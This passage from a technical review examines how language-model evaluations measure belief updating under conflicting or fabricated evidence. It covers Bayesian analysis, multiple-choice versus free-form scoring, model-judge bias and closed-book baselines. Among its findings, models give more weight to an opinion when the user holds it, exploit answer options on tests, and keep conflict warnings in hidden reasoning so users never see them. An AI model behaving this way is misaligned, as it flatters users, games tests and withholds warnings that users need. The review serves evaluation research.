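A rating is also not a probability. A model might answer 3 because it considers a claim 50% likely or because it has no view, and the step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same amount of evidence as the step from 3 to 4. An average of 3 could come from a model that answered 3 every time or from one that fully believed half of the claims and fully rejected the rest. GPT-5's ratings of the easiest claims varied widely from claim to claim once it saw the evidence, with a standard deviation of 1.29.

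Some of the increase may have been reasonable. Domain experts rated 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and a reader who sees credible evidence but cannot check it should usually believe the claim more. Since all the claims were false, the test penalizes any increase. Adding true claims with genuine evidence of similar quality would show whether models respond differently to genuine and fabricated evidence.

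The ratings corresponded to some changes in behavior. When the researchers asked the models for advice, the fabricated evidence led them to replace cautious recommendations, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier ones in 29% of cases. Giving the models a separate analysis of the intent behind the evidence reduced the change in their ratings.

### What Bayes' rule requires

To decide whether a change of belief is too large, we need to know how large it should be. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The rule is:

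odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of evidence is 10 × log₁₀ of the Bayes factor, in units called decibans, so evidence that multiplies the odds by ten has a weight of 10 decibans. Evidence against a claim has a negative weight.

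Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in its memory answer and only one other answer is possible. It reads passages from independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. A passage supporting the memory answer has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or about 6 decibans, and a passage against it has a factor of 1/4, or about −6 decibans.

| Passages | Odds of the memory answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
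| None | 9 | 0.90 |
| One against | 9/4 = 2.25 | 0.69 |
| One for, one against | 9 × 4/4 = 9 | 0.90 |
| Two against | 9/16 = 0.56 | 0.36 |

Two equally credible passages on opposite sides cancel out and leave the probability at 0.9. The 80% figure does not matter, because any two equal and opposite weights add up to zero. A model that picks the more probable answer should therefore keep its memory answer every time, which gives an M_R of 1. If the researchers kept only questions the model answers correctly from memory, its TendCM will also be 1. The model would get these perfect scores without distinguishing between the passages.

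In the last two rows of the table, the ideal reader shows a more extreme form of what Xie and colleagues called confirmation bias. It always switches when two passages oppose its memory answer and never switches when one passage supports that answer and one opposes it.

This defense of sticking to memory has two conditions. First, the model's confidence must match its accuracy. Bayes' rule determines how much to change a belief but not where to start, so a model that is 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will reach bad conclusions even if it follows the rule. Second, the supporting passage must add something new. If it repeats a Wikipedia article that the model learned in training, the model's initial probability already reflects that evidence. The passage then has a Bayes factor close to 1, and the probability should fall to about 0.69.

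A model's probabilities can show that it distinguishes better sources from worse ones even when its answers do not. If its confidence in the memory answer is still 0.9, but one source is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the Bayes factors are 4 and 1.5. When the better source supports the memory answer and the other opposes it, the odds become 9 × 4/1.5 = 24 and the probability 0.96. When the better source opposes the memory answer and the other supports it, the odds become 9 × 1.5/4 = 3.4 and the probability 0.77. The best answer is the same in both cases, so M_R and TendCM cannot show whether the model noticed which source was better. A test could show this by swapping the sources and measuring the change in probability.

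Using odds also corrects a distortion in SP. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.70 has a weight of about 3.7 decibans. The same evidence raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. A model that strongly favors whatever is labeled A starts close to 0 or 1, so its SP will be small even if it gives sources a lot of weight. This may partly explain why Schuster and colleagues measured weaker source preferences in models with a stronger bias toward one position.

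### Weighing biological evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) compared changes in models' beliefs with the results of real experiments. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has about 96,000 hypotheses about the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A model reads up to 16 related experimental results and states the probability that a further, unseen experiment supports the hypothesis.

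One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a cancer drug, increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. One result shows that the drug decreased the gene's activity in lung cancer cells, and another shows a similar-sized increase in skin cancer cells. Neither result is misinformation. The model has to judge how relevant each one is to stomach cells. The unseen experiment supported the hypothesis.

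Igoe and colleagues scored the stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are true, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

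| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored significantly worse than a constant answer of 0.5, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). The paper describes them as not significantly better than that baseline, but their 95% intervals lie entirely above 0.25. Both were still well above chance at ranking true hypotheses over false ones. They scored poorly because the probabilities they gave were mostly too low.

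The rescaled scores confirm this. The researchers used known outcomes for other hypotheses to fit a shift and a scaling factor to each model's log-odds. This hardly changed the rankings, but it lowered the error to 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.200 for Claude Opus 5. Part of the original error probably came from the models' starting probabilities. The source data are imbalanced, but the researchers chose hypotheses so that exactly half were true. A model that starts with a probability below 0.5 for hypotheses of this kind scores worse on such a test, however well it weighs the evidence. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

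A second measure, the update slope β, tests whether the model changes its belief by the right amount, regardless of where it started. Each time the model reads a new result, the change in its log-odds is the weight it gave that result. The researchers sorted these changes into five groups by size. For each group, they calculated how much more often the hypothesis proved true than after changes close to zero, comparing only cases in which the model had started from a similar belief. β is the slope of the line relating these outcomes to the size of the changes. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size, and a slope below 1 means they were too large. For example, a model that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has multiplied the odds by nine. If β is 0.5, the outcomes justify multiplying them only by three, the square root of nine, so the model should have stopped at 0.75.

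Every model had a β below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning had the lowest, 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Ibis0, which is the same Qwen model after the researchers trained it on this task with rewards based on the Brier score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between the two.

The measurement somewhat overstates the overreaction. On this test, the researchers drew only one reply from each text-writing model at each step, so each stated probability partly reflects chance. Random jumps look like responses to evidence but are unrelated to the outcome, so they push β toward zero. The Ibis0 classifier computes its probability without randomness, so its β of 0.41 is firmer evidence of overreaction, though only in that one model.

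The calculation also leaves out cases in which the stated probability did not change. For the version of Ibis0 with a β of 0.89, those were 68% of cases. A model that ignored most of the evidence and responded correctly to the rest could therefore have a slope close to 1.

The models did better on the direction of the changes than on their size. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting evidence and lowered it after opposing evidence. The models were worse at judging relevance. In the drug experiments, for example, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to more specific measurements that experts had ranked higher.

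One experiment closely resembles the case of two equally credible opposing passages. The researchers took a supporting result, made an equal and opposite version of it, and presented each one alone and then both together. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate weights. GPT-5.6 Sol departed from this sum by 0.26 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55, and Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning by 7.54. If the two separate weights had canceled exactly, a departure of 7.54 decibans would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.85 or 0.15. A low figure does not prove good judgment, because a model that ignored both results would score zero. The order of the evidence had little effect on most models.

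When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the biological fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Separating them seems to require knowledge of the field.

### Consistency with the model's own probabilities

EDB-Bio needs known outcomes. Without them, researchers can still check whether a model's probabilities fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used pairs of rival statements, such as "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" and the same sentence with Jane Austen. The evidence might be "I prefer reading social observers". For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem gives:

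P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) = [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The researchers obtained each probability from the model separately. They then compared the change that the model's likelihoods implied with the actual change. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and it generally rose with model size.

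A correlation ignores size, so a model that made every change half as large as it should would still score a perfect 1. The slope of actual against expected changes was 0.48 for the same Qwen model, so its changes were about half the expected size. The slope was below 1 for every model, which means that all of them changed too little. β in EDB-Bio was also below 1, but it divides the justified change by the actual one, so there it means that the changes were too large. The two results do not contradict each other. Imran and colleagues tested only base models of up to 14 billion weights, and they compared each model with its own probabilities instead of with real outcomes.

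*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, a sequence of 100 coin flips, for which the correct probability of heads can be calculated at every step. If every degree of bias is equally likely at the start, that probability after t flips with h heads is (1 + h)/(2 + t). After three heads in four flips, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1.

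In another task, the models saw how someone had rated a series of films and had to predict that person's rating of one other film, which stayed the same throughout. Larger models were better at identifying which of four types of viewer the person was, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Similarly, a model may recognize that one conflicting passage is more credible than another and still fail to use this in its answer, as GPT-4o appeared to do on MisBench.

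Comparing a model with its own probabilities also helps separate the effect of evidence from that of social pressure. A user's opinion can be legitimate evidence, so a model that moves toward it is not necessarily trying to please. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for an initial probability, for the probability of the evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, and for a final probability. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. From the first three, Bayes' rule gives 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16) = 0.75, so the model's final 0.9 is too high given its earlier answers. *BASIL* then repeated the question with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and again with the same opinion from the user. Any extra movement when the opinion is the user's is a response to who holds it. Several models showed such movement. In models that otherwise changed their beliefs too little,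 it sometimes happened to bring the result closer to Bayes' rule.

A model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that treats forum jokes as highly reliable could recommend putting glue on pizza.

### What the numbers stand for

The probability that a model will write a word can differ from the model's estimate that a claim is true. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to "Predict the next flip" and treated the probability of the "heads" option as the model's estimate for the coin. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.99 may therefore have correctly estimated 75% and be choosing the likelier side. The larger models' apparent overconfidence could partly be good prediction, which researchers could check by asking for the percentage chance of heads. SP has the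 same ambiguity, since a model that considers a civil registry slightly more credible than another source might reasonably choose the registry's answer every time.

Wording can also make probabilities misleading. The Pythia study used only the probability of the first token, which cannot distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" if both start with the same token. Imran and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a statement, so a common phrase can score higher than a rare one regardless of which is true.

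Providers of closed models often do not reveal token probabilities. Even when they do, a model that reasons before answering has usually chosen an option by the time it writes the letter, so the probability of that letter is close to 1. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a number. Stated numbers are coarse. In EDB-Bio, each model that wrote its probabilities used fewer than 100 different values across more than 13,000 replies.

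A model's stated numbers may also differ from its behavior, as in the 38 comparisons in which models named one source as more credible and followed the other. Atwell and colleagues treat a stated probability as a commitment made in the model's output, and make no claim about an inner state behind it. This is enough to test whether the model's statements are consistent, but not to predict how it will answer an ordinary question. For example, a model might rate a claim as 40% likely when asked for a number but repeat it without qualification in a reply, which is all the user sees.

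## Multiple-choice questions compared with free-form answers

Many of the scores so far come from multiple-choice questions, but users mostly read answers in a model's own words. The format can change the result considerably. Gringras (2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding*) found that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted a user's stated opinion 42% of the time when it picked from listed answers and 75% of the time when it wrote its own to the same questions.

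### One question in both formats

Suppose a model reads the report of Spain's 2026 win and the 2023 profile of the Argentine team, and the question is who holds the World Cup. A multiple-choice version might offer Spain, Argentina, Brazil and "Not sure". If the model picks Spain, a program can score the answer by reading one letter. Without options, the model might write any of these:

| Free-form answer | Matching option |
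|---|---|
| "Spain." | Spain |
| "Spain. One document names Argentina, but it dates from 2023." | Spain |
| "Argentina won in 2022 and Spain in 2026." | Spain, by implication |
| "Argentina, according to the team profile." | Argentina |
| "The documents disagree. One says Spain and the other Argentina." | None |

A program that searched for the two names would find both in three of these replies. The main argument for multiple choice is that it avoids this ambiguity. Peng and colleagues turned MisBench's open questions into multiple-choice ones to limit the range of replies and make it easier to trace which knowledge the model had used. Fixed options also avoid the cost and errors of a model judge.

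Reading the letter of the chosen option is reliable only if the model states it in a fixed form. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods of identifying the chosen option with human judgments on 1,000 replies from eight small models. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A program that looked for phrases such as "The answer is C" reached 0.98 when the prompt specified an answer format, but 0.84 when the models reasoned step by step first. Requiring a format also lowered the models' average score on science and mathematics questions, from 46.1% to 43.6%.

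Models trained to extract answers agreed with people more often, but they handled contradictory replies badly. For example, one reply reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies like this, which an extractor should mark as having no valid answer. The better of two extractors marked only 1.9% of them correctly. It also caught only 10.9% of replies that argued for several options. Conflict tests make such replies more likely because the prompt may contain arguments for two answers.

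In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick an answer, which is a separate skill from producing one, and that models are not consistent across the two. They estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations involve evaluating or comparing answers. They would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension and for judging objective facts. For other tasks, they recommend short written answers, or a choice with an explanation.

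In their example of an explained choice, the question is what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The model picks "fuel" but then explains that all three are forms of energy. The letter alone would suggest that the model lacked this knowledge. In the World Cup example, an explanation would distinguish the first two replies in the table, which get the same score even though only one warns the user that a document is out of date.

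### What the options give away

Options also supply information. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion weights scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason with the options in view. Some of that gain comes from lucky guesses, so the researchers subtracted the amount that guessing would explain:

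E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is accuracy with options, A_FT is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. A model that knew a share A_FT of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to get A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k right. E is A_MC minus this expected score. If a model scores 60% without options, guessing the rest from four options would bring it to 70%, so a score of 90% with options gives an E of 0.20.

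E was positive for most models and generally higher for those trained to reason at length. Strict grading may have inflated E, because the researchers used rules to check free-form answers as numbers, formulas or short text, so a correct answer in unexpected words could be marked wrong.

The models seldom just worked out an answer and picked the nearest option. In reasoning models, this accounted for about 23% of the cases in which the options turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some models could beat chance when shown only the options. Replacing the right option with "No other option is correct" on some questions lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably help. Having the model reason before it saw the options worked better, and multiple-choice scores then remained a good guide to free-form performance.

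The 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its actual mistake. This complicates conflict tests, which treat choosing the misinformation option as a sign that the passage misled the model.

Machine-written options can make the problem worse. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo had written many of the wrong options. Conflict tests often use generated answers too, and researchers can check them by giving a model the options without the question or passages.

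Answer options reveal more in single-passage conflict tests than in paired-passage ones. In a paired-passage test, the passages already contain both rival answers, so listing them adds little except the chance to eliminate a third answer that neither passage mentions. In a single-passage test, the passage supports only the false answer, and the options add the correct one to the prompt. MisBench's single-passage scores were low even with the correct answer listed. They might be lower still without it, although repeating the false answer in the options could also have lowered them.

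### The same questions with and without options

Gringras compared the formats on 220 matched questions. Five models answered each question in both formats, once directly and once through a system that combined three answers. Seventy of the questions tested whether the model resisted an opinion the user had stated. These resemble a single-passage test, with the opinion in place of the passage. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the opinion.

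| Model | With options | Free-form | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 32.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 16.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 2.9 |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points on multiple-choice questions and trails it by 15 on free-form ones. This may be because the options include the answer the user would like, whereas a model writing freely has to come up with it.

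However, a program read the chosen letters, while a model judged the free-form answers, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. A judge that was equally lenient to every model would raise all five scores, so that leniency alone would not easily explain gaps as different as 2.9 and 32.9 points. But a judge might be more lenient towards some models' writing than others'.

Which format scored higher also depended on the questions. Free-form scores were higher than multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (85.0% against 79.3%), and on BBQ, which tests social bias (99.2% against 94.3%). Multiple-choice scores were higher on MMLU, a set of general exam questions (85.4% against 76.2%). Part of that advantage came from questions that make little sense without their options. Removing three such questions out of 50 reduced the gap in the direct answers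 from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Multiple-choice options may lower accuracy when they include a tempting falsehood and raise it when the right answer is hard to recall. Conflict tests usually involve both conditions, so we can't assume that multiple choice makes models look better or worse.

Another of Gringras's experiments kept the scoring method the same and changed how many model calls received the answer options. A system split each question among several calls, most of which did not receive the options, and a final call picked an option. Gringras then added the options to every call, along with an instruction to consider them. The number of acceptable answers out of 200 rose from 157 to 186 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 146 to 158 for GPT-5.2, but stayed at 143 for Llama 4 Maverick. So for some models, having the options changed the result, either alone or combined with the instruction.

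### Whether the model mentions the conflict

A user who supplies a false document needs to know that something is wrong with it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* measured how often answers from five current models point this out. Its questions came from Xie and colleagues' PopQA test, FaithEval, and the psychology, economics and health parts of MMLU-Pro. It kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no passage. That check was multiple choice, so a model may have selected some correct answers that it could not have produced without the options.

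Each model then read a false passage, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and picked an option. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the justification explicitly mentioned a conflict between the passage's main claim and the model's prior knowledge. It separately judged the model's reasoning, which chat products often hide.

Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict, although every prompt contained one. The paper shows the separate rates only in charts, but the models differed clearly:

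| Model | Answers chosen | Mentions of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Kept the right answer relatively often | The most of any model |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Kept the right answer relatively often | Far fewer than GPT-5.4, and more in the justification than in the reasoning |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Followed the passage more often | Far fewer than GPT-5.4, and more in the reasoning than in the justification |
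| Qwen3.6-27B | Followed the passage more often | Far fewer than GPT-5.4, and more in the reasoning than in the justification |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Followed the passage more often | Far fewer than GPT-5.4, and more in the reasoning than in the justification |

For Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, the reasoning sometimes contained a warning that never reached the user.

The models adopted the false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose passages openly contradict common knowledge. The psychology passages misled the models most often and drew the fewest warnings.

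Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when its justification mentioned the conflict. This may be because a model that rejects a passage has to justify its choice, so the result does not show that mentioning the conflict helps a model resist misinformation. In most failures, the model adopted the false answer without mentioning the conflict. Sometimes, especially with Gemini and Qwen, it pointed out the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway. M_R counts both as answers from the passage, but a user who is told about the conflict can check the answer.

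The researchers then replaced the multiple-choice questions with realistic tasks. One question describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest and very low blood pressure. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. The false document recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. In the multiple-choice version, the model answers with one letter. In the task version, the user asks for help updating an emergency department's trauma protocol using the false document. The model can write the protocol as requested, correct the error while writing it, or refuse and offer something else.

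GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, but was less likely to mention a conflict when it did the task. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 complied less often with high-stakes requests than with low-stakes versions of the same requests, which might concern personal study notes.

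The same false claim appeared as a social media post, an encyclopedia-style article or a formal paper. As the style became more formal, the models were less likely to make clear which statements came from the document and which came from their own knowledge.

The models also warned of the conflict less often as the false claims became more plausible, from nearly all replies for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. But the five models supplied the plausibility ratings themselves, so the two measures are not independent. If they failed to recognize that a claim was false, they would both rate it as highly plausible and give no warning.

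As a control, the researchers gave the models documents that supported the right answers. The judge recorded far fewer conflicts, though still some, which suggests that it was mostly responding to real disagreements. The paper does not report how often the judge agreed with people.

### Scoring answers in the model's own words

The simplest methods compare words. Exact match requires the reply to be identical to a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. Token overlap gives partial credit. If P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, the usual score is:

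F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

F1 cannot distinguish between opposite answers when a reply names both candidates. For example, if the reply is "Spain, not Argentina" and the reference is "Spain", one of the reply's three words matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The reply also scores 0.5 against the reference "Argentina", and "Argentina, not Spain" scores 0.5 against either reference.

People can grade free-form answers, but they are slow and expensive, and they agree much more on some questions than on others. Molfese and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.985 when identifying which option a reply had chosen. For the ContextConflict dataset, two annotators judged whether summaries treated conflicting passages evenly, and their kappa was only 0.52. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, that means they agreed 76% of the time.

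Model judges are cheaper, and they grade much more accurately when given a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check free-form answers. They measured the judges' agreement with that program using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa.

| Scoring method | Agreement with the checking program |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice version of the problems | 0.26 |
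| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B comparing with a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 comparing with a reference answer | 0.98 |

A very small model given the reference answer outperformed a very large one without it. Most of the multiple-choice errors were on problems that the tested model solved only when it was given options. However, mathematical answers are short and definite, while replies about conflicting documents are often neither.

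### Judges that trust their own knowledge

A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced right reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade replies against them. A judge following the instructions should accept any reply that matches the reference, even if it knows the reference is false. These are some results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with randomly chosen replacements of the same general type:

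| Judge | Grading accuracy, original reference | Grading accuracy, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the replies matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored less than that, which means it also accepted at least 27.6% of the replies that contradicted the reference. More plausible replacements caused smaller drops, such as GPT-4o's fall from 99.1% to 77.1%.

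The judges could follow a false reference. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell when the reference contradicted the judge's own answer, and it fell further when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one.

A judge's own knowledge could bias a conflict test by making a model look less misled than it is. To count misinformation answers, the judge has to match replies to a false answer, and it may miss some matches if that answer contradicts its knowledge. Suppose a model gives 40 correct answers and 60 misinformation answers, for a TendCM of −0.2. If the judge recognizes all the correct answers but only 40 of the false ones, and labels the remaining 20 "other", TendCM rises to 0.

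Researchers can ask the judge which of two unlabeled answers a reply endorses, instead of asking whether the reply is right. They would still need to check the results against human labels, because Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not remove the problem. GPT-5's drop was small, so a better judge can avoid most of it.

### Measuring balance

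When passages disagree for legitimate reasons, such as different political views, there is no single answer to match. For these cases, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* introduced a balance score that estimates how much each passage contributed to a reply. A small separate model, Llama-3.2-1B, calculates how predictable the reply's words are with different sets of passages in the prompt. Let v(S) be the average log-probability of the reply's words given the set S. A passage's contribution is its Shapley value, which averages how much the passage adds to v over every order in which the passages could arrive. For two passages, the first one's contribution is:

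φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

Suppose v is −3.0 with no passages, −2.0 with only the first, −2.6 with only the second and −1.8 with both. The first passage contributes ½(1.0 + 0.8) = 0.9 and the second ½(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3, so their shares are 75% and 25%. The researchers set negative contributions to zero, then use a normalized Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the shares are. With two passages, this is the difference between the shares, here 0.5. A lower balance score means a more balanced reply, with 0 for equal contributions and 1 when everything came from one passage.

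The researchers compared the score with two annotators' judgments of 108 replies. The score agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, though they often disagreed. Its kappa was 0.52 with one annotator and 0.50 with the other. GPT-5 as a judge did slightly better, at 0.55 and 0.56.

The dataset uses accuracy as its measure for misinformation because a reply should not give equal weight to a true and a false passage. The score measures how predictable a reply is, not whether the reply endorses a passage. If a reply quotes a claim to reject it, including the passage with that claim in the prompt may make the reply more predictable, and the score would then credit the passage.

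### Using both formats on the same questions

Since each format hides something, the best design runs both. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) came close, with open-ended and four-option versions of its questions, but its experiments used only the open-ended ones. A fuller protocol could work like this:

1. Give the model the question and passages without options, and let it answer in its own words.
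2. Continue that conversation by showing the options and asking for a choice.
3. In a new conversation, give the same question and passages with the options from the start. Ask for a short explanation before the letter.
4. Run steps 1 and 3 again without changes, to find out how often answers vary by chance.
5. Remove the letters and have the same judge score the explanations and the free-form answers. Record which answer each one endorses and, separately, whether it mentions the conflict. Have people check a sample that includes many replies naming both candidates.

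The options should include the correct answer, the misinformation answer, a third answer and "unsure", plus "the passages disagree" in a paired test. Researchers should shuffle the options, because their order can affect the choice. Using one judge for both formats reduces the confusion between the effects of format and scoring in Gringras's comparison.

Disagreements between steps 1 and 3 then have different likely explanations:

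| Free-form answer | Option chosen | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Correct | The list reminded the model of the right answer, or it guessed or eliminated |
| Correct | Misinformation | The listed falsehood attracted the model, or its letter did not match its intended answer |
| Both answers, with no choice | Correct or misinformation | The forced choice hid the model's uncertainty |
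| Unsure | Correct | The model recognized an answer it could not recall, or guessed |

Step 2 helps choose between them. If a model writes "Argentina" and then switches to Spain as soon as it sees the list, the options probably changed its answer. If it stays with Argentina but picks Spain in step 3, seeing the options while reasoning probably caused the switch.

The free-form result matters more for predicting what users will read, while the multiple-choice result is more relevant to a system that selects among candidate answers.

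The totals can hide many of these disagreements. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly only with options and another 8 correctly only without them. Its multiple-choice accuracy is 12 points higher, with a standard error of √(20 + 8 − 12²/100)/100, or about 5.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 22 points. The two formats disagree on 28 questions. If two runs in the same format disagree on only 5, the format is changing many individual answers, but if they disagree on 25, most of the 28 disagreements are ordinary variation and mainly the 12-point difference remains to be explained.

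## Finding out what the model believed beforehand

We can tell from a conflict test that a passage changed a model's answer only if we know what the model would have answered without the passage. Researchers usually check this with a closed-book filter, asking each question with no passage and keeping those the model answers correctly, as Peng and colleagues did for MisBench. But a model can answer correctly by guessing, or fail to recall something it learned.

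### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. About 150 of its 600 guesses will be correct, so a filter that keeps only correctly answered questions will keep about 550. The model did not know the answers to about 27% of those.

These lucky guesses make the model look easier to mislead. Suppose it keeps half of the answers it knows when a false passage contradicts them, but always follows the passage when it was only guessing. Its M_R is 0.50 on the 400 questions it knows, but 200/550, or 0.36, on the full filtered set.

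Requiring two independent correct answers leaves about 38 lucky guesses, since the chance of guessing right twice is one in sixteen. They make up 9% of the filtered set, and M_R rises to 0.46. But repeated guesses are rarely independent. If the model picks one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and its most frequent choice is right on a quarter of the questions, about 78 lucky guesses pass. Shuffling the options helps if the model favors a position, but not if it favors a plausible-looking answer. Free-form questions make lucky guesses much rarer, because a model that has never learned the year of a census is unlikely to guess it.

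The filter also makes some chance changes in answers look like effects of the passage. If researchers asked the 550 questions again with no passage, the model would get about 438 right, or 80%. The other 112 answers would change although nothing had contradicted them, and about a third of those would match the false answer by chance. A second run without a passage measures this effect. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, uses a related control, separately counting how often right answers become wrong after a false passage and after an irrelevant one.

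Filters that remove questions the models can already answer have the opposite bias. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long documents, drops any question that at least two of three models answer correctly without the documents. The prompt tells the models to abstain if they are not confident, which reduces guessing. The paper warns that the three models' closed-book scores on the remaining 1,414 questions are too low to serve as an independent baseline, because the filter kept only questions that most of these models had not answered correctly.

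### Knowledge that one question misses

A model that gives a wrong closed-book answer may still have learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text of an article up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model's weights, if more than half of the model's gradable replies to either task were right.

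The test for whether a model knew a fact was harder. Without seeing an article, the model had to get more than half of its replies right on each of four questions. Two of these questions reversed the direction of the original text. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

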